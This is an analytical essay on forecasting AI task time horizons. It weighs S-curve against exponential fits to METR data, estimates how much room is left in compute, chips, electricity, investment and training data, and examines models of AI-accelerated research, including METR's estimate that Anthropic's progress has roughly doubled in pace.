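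Fitting the logarithm of the horizon tests exponential growth more directly than fitting the horizon in hours, because it gives equal percentage errors equal weight. Minimising errors in hours may still be reasonable for someone who wants to predict next year's horizon in hours. A fair comparison requires fitting both curves to the same quantity.

Even then, a logistic curve's smaller error on past data would be weak evidence that growth follows an S-curve. A logistic curve has three adjustable numbers (its ceiling, growth rate and inflection date), while an exponential has two. With a high enough ceiling, a logistic curve can match any exponential over the period of the data as closely as needed. Its best fit is therefore never worse than the exponential's, even when the true growth is exponential.

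Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call their comparison unfair because the two fits minimise different errors, and they note that they measured all errors on the same models they used for fitting. They say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they describe a plateau as a highly plausible alternative. Alexander presents the curve as their prediction without mentioning this caution. Still, their title and their claim that the data don't support exponential growth are stronger than these caveats justify. Their analysis supports only the weaker claim that METR's data in early 2026 could not exclude an S-curve.

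### A product of S-curves

The paper's second proposal divides AI capability into two components. Base ability comes mainly from training larger models on more data, and reasoning comes from further training in working through problems at length. Each component follows its own S-curve, and capability is the product of the two:

capability = base ability × reasoning

Multiplying base ability by reasoning makes sense if a task requires both. A model that knows nothing about a program can't repair it by reasoning, and a model that knows a lot but loses track of its plan will fail at long tasks. When Ge and colleagues fitted this formula to METR's data, they got an inflection point in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. They say the decision to multiply the components is critical to their theory and needs much more validation.

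They also prove a theorem about any number of components. Let S be a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and suppose that k components of the same shape reach their inflection points one after another, separated by a sufficiently long interval a:

capability = S(t − a) × S(t − 2a) × … × S(t − ka)

At first, all k components grow exponentially, and capability's percentage growth rate is the sum of theirs. Each time a component saturates, it stops contributing and the rate falls by one step. After all k have saturated, growth stops unless a new component appears.

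Suppose capability is the product of three components that each double every year until they level off, one after another. Capability doubles every four months at first, then every six months, then every twelve, and then it levels off. Between these slowdowns, growth is close to exponential. A forecaster who looks at one of those periods sees a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart, with little sign of the next slowdown.

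The theorem gives a plausible way for exponential growth to end, but the recent data don't match it. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the start, so the doubling time of a product of a fixed set of logistic curves can only get longer. METR's doubling time has instead fallen from about seven months to less than four.

Ge and colleagues could reply that reasoning was a new component when it appeared in 2024, and that a new component can speed growth up. That seems right, but their predicted plateau then depends on no third component appearing. They acknowledge that they modelled only two and that others, such as better training data and new network designs, could be treated separately. A forecaster can't work out from the theorem how many components there will be, just as an engineer can't work out from staggered S-curves when the next technology will arrive.

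### How the first forecast fared

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the same month the paper appeared. METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, more than three times the ceiling implied by the S-curve. That ratio overstates the S-curve's error, because METR had changed its set of tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the ceiling rises by the same proportion, it becomes about five to six hours, roughly half of Opus 4.6's horizon.

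The confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is wide partly because METR had only 19 software tasks that it expected to take people more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few long tasks, the result also depends on how METR analyses the data. The table shows how much some of the analysis choices METR examined would change the result.

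| Analysis | Opus 4.6's horizon |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 12 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use a different curve for success against task length | as low as about 8 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human task times | about 8 hours, possibly below 5 |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |

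Occasional failures on very easy tasks make METR's fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length and the estimated horizon rises. Replacing those failures with successes makes the curve steeper, which lowers the horizon.

Leaving out the public tasks makes a large difference because of a few AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at three of these, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in none of its attempts at one, a quarter at another and half at the third. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the difference simply shows how strongly a few tasks can affect the result.

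Most of these adjustments leave Opus 4.6 above the S-curve's ceiling. A large enough correction for errors in the human times could bring it below, but would probably also lower the figures for the other recent models, and so lower the ceiling.

Horizons at 80% success are a useful check because they fall among shorter tasks, and METR has many more of those. tdo gives 20 minutes for o3 and 25 minutes for GPT-5, while METR's analysis implies a little over an hour for Opus 4.6. A logistic curve with its inflection point in June 2025 would have levelled off at about 40 minutes. The January change of tasks may explain some of the difference, but these figures also show no sign of a plateau.

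Later models clearly show that the first S-curve failed. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Using harder tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that by November the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

METR also estimates that progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as before October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) gives the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Even the lower end implies that progress sped up when the S-curve predicted a marked slowdown.

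### The second forecast is harder to judge

Ge and colleagues' second forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. The last model on METR's original chart dates from May, which is too early to test this forecast. Horizons on the new tasks show no plateau and double about every 3.6 months.

However, the two forecasts haven't had long to diverge. If reasoning reached half its ceiling in June 2026, it could still double, and base ability could still rise slightly, so capability could a little more than double. At METR's latest rate, horizons would have doubled about 1.4 times between mid-June and late November. The second forecast therefore looks too low, but by less than the usual uncertainty in one model's horizon. If horizons keep doubling at this rate until mid-2027, they will be about ten times as long as in June 2026, well above the second forecast's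 ceiling.

Both forecasts also fit the pattern that Sandberg and colleagues found, in which fitted inflection points fall near the date of the forecast. The inflection point of Ge and colleagues' first curve was eight months before February 2026, and that of the reasoning component in their second curve was four months after.

Forecasters who extended the exponential have had trouble too. In January, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of 2026, a little above the trend since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20. Cotra put the chance of more than 15 hours at 80% and of more than 40 at 20%. In March, after METR's result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours on tasks like those in METR's existing set, if anyone could measure it.

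Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 100 would take about three doublings in ten months. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is within the January range and far below the revised forecast. But the November tasks are different and harder, so that result doesn't show what the best models would have scored on tasks like the old ones.

The change of tasks could also mislead someone looking for an S-curve. A line from 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November implies a doubling about every eight months, which looks like a sharp slowdown. On the new tasks alone, the doubling time is less than half as long. Most of the apparent slowdown could come from joining results on two different sets of tasks.

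### Eight curves tested on later models

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted the results of models not used to fit them. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, which tests whether models can write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's horizons, so a straight line on that measure represents exponential growth in the horizons.

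The eight candidates fitted to the logarithm of the horizon were a single straight line, a slightly accelerating line, a line that could change slope once, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. An exponential fitted to the logarithm is a double exponential in the horizon, which means the horizon's percentage growth rate grows exponentially.

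Epoch AI first fitted all eight curves to METR's horizons for models released up to January 2024 and compared their predictions with later results. It then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves and repeated the process. It chose in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also checked whether the ranking depended on a single result, and prepared the data in four ways to test whether the choice of models mattered.

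On the three measures that showed acceleration, the separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so we can't tell from the data exactly how growth is speeding up. After METR's January revision, a single exponential fitted the combined old and new estimates slightly less well than it had fitted the old ones (METR, 2026).

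WeirdML was the exception. A single straight line predicted its results best, with no sign of acceleration. One possible reason is that models have only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that AI companies haven't focused on in recent training. Another is that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect.

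Epoch AI warns that the three measures that show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. The division between reasoning models and others is also imprecise, because companies began using more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time.

The comparison is better evidence than a fit to past data, but none of the eight curves was an S-curve, and Epoch AI didn't allow the quadratic or the slightly accelerating line to bend downward. So a slowdown could have shown up only as a gentler slope in the line with a break or in the line for reasoning models. The slope for reasoning models was steeper, which is evidence against a slowdown before April 2026 but not against a later one.

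The other weakness is hindsight. Epoch AI tested the curves on models outside the fitted data, but it chose the curves in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had changed the pace of progress. The two lines describe what happened, but a forecaster in January 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for models that didn't yet exist.

Although they reach different conclusions, Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues both separate reasoning from the abilities that models had before it. Epoch AI represents reasoning models with a steeper line that never levels off, while Ge and colleagues give reasoning a separate S-curve. Results from the models tested so far support a steeper line, but they can't establish how long it will last.

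### What a good test requires

In the later version of their paper, Ge and colleagues call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. A good test would require both sides to publish their curves in advance, with uncertainty ranges, and to measure errors on the same scale. The candidates should include S-curves with a wide range of ceilings. The test should run long enough for the predictions to differ by more than the measurement uncertainty.

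For METR's time horizons, it takes about a year to distinguish continued exponential growth from a slowdown. Suppose one forecaster expects horizons to double every four months and another expects growth to slow immediately to a doubling every eight months. Their predictions differ by a factor of 1.7 after six months, 2.8 after a year and 4.8 after 18 months. METR says its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so a single model released after six months would not show which forecaster was right. Testing several models on the same tasks would help, because ErnestScribbler found that errors in the task times affect the doubling time much less than the horizons themselves.

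The tasks must also remain difficult enough throughout the test. METR's earlier set had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so it could not have shown whether the horizon rose to 100 hours or levelled off at 40. Adding longer tasks is also a problem because, Cotra argues, very long projects are often collections of shorter ones. Several people can divide a month of programming between them, but they would find it nearly impossible to split an hour spent finding one fault.

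If most long projects can be divided in this way, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of almost any length. Its horizon could then rise sharply without a comparable rise in ability. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, since dividing up a six-month project might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested using the time a large team would need as a better measure of difficulty.

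Even a well-run test can rule out only S-curves that bend during the period it covers. Suppose the time horizon follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work. The current horizon of 27 hours would be 2.7% of that ceiling and still growing at about 97% of its initial percentage rate. The doubling time would have lengthened from 3.5 months at the start to 3.6 months now, which is far too small a change to measure. Yet the curve would reach its inflection point in about a year and a half. With a ceiling of a million hours, the data up to now would look almost the same, but the inflection point would come nearly three years later.

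## Which resources limit AI's growth, and how much room is left?

Most inputs to AI progress can double one to five more times before they reach the nearest known limit, and reaching it would probably slow progress rather than stop it. Companies lengthen their models' time horizons by using more computing power, electricity, data, money and researchers, all of which are finite.

The table shows the estimated room left for each input. Most of the growth rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Some limits are firmer than others. The limit for money is only a precedent, the peak share of US output that the 2000s housing boom reached.

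| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | Nearest known limit | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | 5-fold | 5 months | 2 × 10²⁹ operations, a 2024 estimate of what is feasible by 2030 | about 5 |
| Length of a training run | 1.4-fold | 2 years | about nine months | less than 1 |
| Computing power of new chips | 2.5-fold | 9 months | all of the world's advanced logic chips, of which AI takes about 12% | about 3 |
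| Power of the largest data centre | 2.3-fold | 10 months | 5 gigawatts at one site | about 2 |
| Spending on chips and data centres | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 6.6% of US output | about 1 |
| Text for training | 2.2-fold, if it keeps pace with compute | 10 months | about 300 trillion tokens | about 1, or 3 with repetition |
| Researchers (OpenAI's staff) | 1.6-fold | 18 months | unknown | unknown |

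### Training compute

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined four constraints on training: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and the unavoidable delays within a calculation. It forecast that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030, and that power would limit growth first, followed by chips.

The largest training run of known size produced xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The forecast run is 400 times as large, or 8.6 doublings away. A company would reach that size in spring 2029 if compute grew fivefold a year, or in late 2029 at the fourfold growth that the study assumed. The forecast looks sound so far, but the evidence is thin because companies rarely reveal the size of their training runs. If the trend has continued, the largest runs now use about ten times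 as much compute as Grok 4 did, and about five doublings remain.

About three-quarters of the doublings in training compute have come from higher spending. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar has risen 49% a year, which together give the fivefold annual growth in compute.

Some of the money paid for longer training runs, but runs can't keep getting longer. A run that takes too long falls behind one that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that the largest will reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and its doubling time would rise from 5.2 months to 6.5. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

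### Chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Training compute can't grow fivefold a year for long if the supply of new chips grows only 2.5-fold. For now, the leading companies can take a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's.

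An AI chip needs logic circuits, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging that joins the two, and all three are scarce. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging but only about 12% of its most advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. They can still get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs, but they have to wait for new factories to get more memory and packaging because there is almost nobody left to outbid. As in Liebig's rule, extra logic can't produce more AI chips without the memory to go with it.

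The packaging shortage is easing. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* projects that the gap between supply and demand will narrow from about 20% to 10% during 2026. Memory may be the harder problem, since its share of component costs has risen from 52% in early 2024 to 63%, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Chip factories take longer to build than data centres. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the lead time at one to two years for an ordinary AI data centre, two to three for a very large one and four to five for a new chip factory. Fast growth makes these delays a bigger problem. If demand for new computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be about 60 times as large when a factory ordered today opens in four and a half years. Better chips would meet some of that demand, but the manufacturer still has to bet on enormous growth,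 risking a chip shortage if it builds too little and an idle factory if it builds too much.

### Electricity

The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and the largest sites now approach one gigawatt. The 2024 study projected that by 2030 a company would have 1 to 5 gigawatts at a single site, or 2 to 45 gigawatts by linking distant sites, as The Decoder reports. At the current rate, the largest site would reach 5 gigawatts in about two years. Linking sites could then allow about three more doublings.

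Planned sites suggest that the largest data centres will grow more slowly than they have recently. The largest today, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should have the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site overtakes it, the largest site's capacity will have doubled about every 11 months between now and then. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

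The world as a whole has plenty of electricity. All data centres, including those that don't run AI, use about 2% of it, according to Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. Delivering power to a particular site quickly is harder. Developers wait two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines, according to *The IEA Weighs in*.

The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that AI-focused data centres will triple their electricity use by 2030, which implies growth of about 25% a year. Recent chip sales suggest much faster growth. If the computing power of new chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and their energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, the power they need grows by about 80% a year. Either chip sales will slow sharply or the IEA is underestimating AI's growth, as it once underestimated the growth of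 solar power.

It isn't clear whether the 2024 study was right that power would become the tightest constraint before chips did. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A shortage of finished data centres is also holding up spending. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late.

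### Money

In May 2026, AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of world output and 3% of US output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

The next table shows how soon AI investment would reach various shares of world output if it started at 1% and world output grew by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

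| Growth of AI investment | Years to 2% | Years to 5% | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% a year | 1.6 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| 70% a year, the recent rate | 1.4 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 170% a year | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The last row shows the investment growth needed to quadruple compute every year once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's chips. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. Investment could grow at 70% a year for several years, but by the early 2030s it would take up a tenth of world economic output.

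Forecasters disagree about how soon investment will slow. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports that analysts expect the largest cloud companies to invest about 3% of US output in every year from 2027 to 2029, so their investment would grow no faster than the economy. The telecom boom of the 1990s peaked at 1.2% of output and the housing boom at 6.6%. In October, the research firm TrendForce forecast that investment by nine companies would rise 60% in 2027, to over $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. This would be about 4.5% of US output, although four of the nine companies are Chinese. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) notes that some of the increase would pay for more expensive components rather than more computing power.

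Lenders have been willing to fund AI's growth before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors lent $30 billion of this with a partial guarantee from the chip company Broadcom. They lent another $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest, against 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI infers that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That inference is persuasive for the next year or two, but the loans depend on revenue continuing to grow. Epoch AI also calculated in June that investment by five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends more on borrowing.

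In early November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments to pay for growth, mostly in computing. About $214 billion of this is conditional or can be cancelled, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). A week later, Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

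These sums fall short of what the current trend would require. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of this spending at fourfold a year. If that continued, Anthropic would spend about $100 billion in the year after September, about $30 billion more than it has committed. By the end of 2030 it would be spending at a rate of $17 trillion a year, or about an eighth of world output. Its commitments up to that date average $106 billion a year. Anthropic can sign more contracts, but its spending can't keep quadrupling every year until the end of 2030 unless the world economy changes radically.

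### Training data

Language models first learn from text, which they process in short pieces called tokens. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, an amount that could double about three times before it matched that stock.

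When developers balance the size of a model against the amount of text, the text needed rises with roughly the square root of training compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, developers therefore need 2.2 times as much text each year. If the largest data sets have grown that fast since Qwen3, they can double only about once more. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that text may already be somewhat scarce relative to the compute available in 2026, and will probably be very scarce by 2028 to 2030.

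Developers can stretch the supply of training text by reusing it. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text were almost as useful as new text, which adds two doublings. Developers can also have models write synthetic text. This risks model collapse, but they can reduce the risk by discarding bad examples and mixing in human writing.

Reinforcement learning is the most important reply to the concern that text will run out, because it lets models learn from their own attempts at tasks with checkable answers. The supply of this data depends on computing power and on how many good problems developers can devise, not on how much people have written. Time horizons have doubled faster since companies adopted this method, so a shortage of text has not yet slowed progress in programming or mathematics. The shortage could still matter in fields where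 only people can judge an answer.

### What slower growth in compute would do

Suppose that a model's time horizon h depends on training compute C through a power law, where a and c are constants:

h = cC^a

If compute grows at rate g, the horizon grows at rate ag, and its doubling time is 0.69/(ag). Halving g doubles the doubling time, but the horizon still grows exponentially. It would stop growing only if compute stopped growing and researchers found no better ways to use it.

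*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a fuller model, in which the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and efficiency improves as companies use compute for experiments. A compute slowdown therefore slows the horizon's growth both directly and by slowing improvements in software. In this model, if the total compute for training and experiments grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

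The power law was tested on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same software. After a correction for how efficiently the developers had used their compute, a single slope accounted for 95% of the variation within the families. With the software held fixed, doubling the compute made the horizon about 37% longer. The gains levelled off slightly among the largest models.

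Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than the trend implies. If the levelling off is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% success arrives seven years late instead of two.

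Growth in the number of human researchers doesn't change the result much. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, and if that continued while compute growth halved, growth in the horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. Staff growth has limits too, since at that rate a company with 5,000 employees would have more than half a million after ten years.

These forecasts start from the assumption that horizons double every seven months. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, although training compute still grows about fivefold a year. Globaia reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Horizons therefore depend less closely on compute than the model implies. The model is still useful for estimating the effect of a slowdown if other things stay the same, but it excludes the possibility that AI researchers could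 make up for scarce compute.

The recent acceleration may have come from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which would be temporary. Reinforcement learning used to take only a small part of training compute, so companies could increase it much faster than their total compute. If a company uses 2% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, it can increase that amount 25-fold, or by 4.6 doublings, by raising the share to half, without adding any compute. After that, reinforcement learning can grow hardly any faster than the total. For this reason, some forecasters expected in early 2026 that horizons would return to doubling every seven months by the end of the year or during 2027.

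The slowdown had not appeared in METR's results by November 2026. The argument could still be right about the mechanism, since companies seldom reveal how they divide their compute, and software improvements may have offset the effect. But using the argument to predict when the slowdown will happen would require knowing what share of compute reinforcement learning takes now.

Even constant spending would allow considerable growth. If companies spent the same amount on chips every year and performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the computing power of new chips would double every 21 months instead of every nine. If training compute, which now doubles about every five months, slowed to the same rate, the proportional rule implies that the horizon's doubling time would rise about fourfold, from 3.6 months to between 14 and 15. Epoch AI similarly expects no "wall" if compute growth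 slows around 2029.

### Room left and room needed

The best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's latest tasks. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000, so the horizon would have to double another 2.6 times to reach a month and 6.2 times to reach a year. It is measured on benchmark tasks, which are cleaner than ordinary work. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* compares a one-month task to a new employee's first project, and advises against extending the trend much beyond one-month tasks.

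The table compares these targets with the inputs that would be available by then if current trends continued, with training compute growing fivefold a year and AI investment growing 70% a year.

| Target and pace | Time needed | Doublings of training compute by then | AI investment by then, share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, doubling every 3.6 months | 9 months | 1.8 | 1.5% |
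| Working month, doubling every 7 months | 18 months | 3.5 | 2.1% |
| Working year, doubling every 3.6 months | 22 months | 4.3 | 2.5% |
| Working year, doubling every 7 months | 43 months | 8.4 | 5.7% |

Training compute has about five doublings left before it reaches the level that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. That is enough for a working month at either pace and a working year at the current pace, but a working year at the slower pace would take about eight times as much compute as Epoch AI thought feasible by then. So if progress slows for some other reason, it also becomes more likely to run into the resource limits.

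Reaching a working year in 22 months would use up most of the room left for growth. The largest data centre would need to grow to nearly 5 gigawatts, and AI investment would take a larger share of US output than the housing boom did. Because gigawatt data centres take about two years to build, companies must already have started building most of the ones they will use by then.

Suppose instead that growth in training compute slows immediately to that of the world's chip supply, 2.5-fold a year. The horizon's doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 6.3 under the proportional rule. Models would then reach a horizon of one working month in about 17 months and one working year in a little over three years.

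## Does AI's part in its own research change the expected curve?

AI's help with research has probably already sped up progress at one leading company, Anthropic, but nobody yet knows whether it will keep speeding progress up. Better AI does more of the research that produces still better AI. Depending on how strong this feedback is, growth can fade, stay exponential or become hyperbolic.

A similar loop made human population growth hyperbolic until people grew richer and began having fewer children. Open Philanthropy argues that AI could restore this loop, because extra output can pay for more AI systems, which produce more ideas.

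### A model of AI that improves itself

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a company gets from a fixed number of chips. Let R be all the research effort spent on the software so far. If both start at 1, a simple model is

A = R^r

The power r is the returns to research, or how many times A doubles for each doubling of R. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that its effort is proportional to A:

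dR/dt = cA

Here c is a constant. Combining the two equations gives

dA/dt = rc × A^(2 − 1/r)

This is the general growth equation dy/dt = k × y^p with p = 2 − 1/r. Growth is exponential if r is exactly 1, slower if r is below 1 and hyperbolic if r is above 1.

The reason is that each doubling of A makes the AI work twice as fast, but the next doubling takes more research. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much research, so it takes twice as long. If r is 1, it takes twice as much research, so the time stays the same. The table assumes the first doubling takes four months.

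| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 341 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 18 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.1 years |

If r stays at 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after about three years. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so r would have to fall below 1 before then, but the model doesn't determine how efficient the software would be by that point.

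### Is r above 1?

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort grows, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. If software efficiency doubled every nine months and cumulative effort every twelve, for example, the ratio of the two growth rates, r, would be about 1.3.

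Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts r above 1. If so, AI that could do all AI research would cause a "software intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating even without more chips. Epoch AI had earlier estimated r at about 1.4 for image recognition. Figures from Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about 5 for transistors per chip but only 0.3 for the US economy.

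The estimates for AI are too uncertain to settle the question. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes much of the disagreement between experts to flawed data and models. For example, computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so an analyst who credits the researchers with all the progress will get an r that is too high for a future in which computing power stays fixed.

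According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, some earlier analyses assumed that software had improved more slowly than it had, and correcting them makes an explosion seem more likely. But much of the measured improvement may come from a few innovations that help more in larger training runs, and AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would gain less from these. Epoch AI also suggests that most software progress may have come from better data rather than better algorithms.

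### Limited chips and slow training

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, as human researchers do. Suppose that labour and computing power matter equally, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of their product. If computing power is fixed, doubling the labour then raises effort by only 41%, or half a doubling. The strength of the whole loop is a product of three numbers:

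strength = (doublings of labour per doubling of software) × (doublings of effort per doubling of labour) × r

Progress accelerates if the strength is above 1. The first two numbers were both 1 in the basic model. If the first stays at 1 but the second is 0.5, an r of 1.4 gives a strength of 0.7, and growth fades. But better software may also make each AI researcher more capable. If each doubling of software then produces two doublings of useful labour, the strength rises to 1.4 and growth accelerates, so an estimate of r alone isn't enough to predict the outcome.

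The second number may also fall over time. If some experiments are indispensable, computing power eventually becomes the scarcest input, and extra AI researchers add almost nothing. Effort then stays constant, and software improves only as a power of time. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that an explosion can happen only if labour can replace computing power and AI improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Labour can replace computing power in the paper's main estimate, but not in another that assumes useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs.

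Eth and Davidson accept that fixed computing power would slow progress but think AI researchers could work around it. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This doesn't help if only the largest experiments are informative, but past progress already reflects that limit. Companies' largest models grew along with their supply of chips, so they have never been able to run many experiments on that scale.

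The other obstacle Eth and Davidson consider is training time. If each new model takes three months to train, there can be only four generations a year, no matter how many AI researchers there are. They reply that better algorithms can also shorten training. If researchers made training 16 times as efficient, they could use a factor of four to cut a three-month run to about three weeks, and the other factor of four to train a better model. Training time therefore slows the loop but doesn't necessarily stop it.

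### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the loop comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

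METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares progress since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
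| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR also found that AI working without people can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

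Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's judgement still deserves some weight, since its staff saw that evidence and, as Mowshowitz notes, had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

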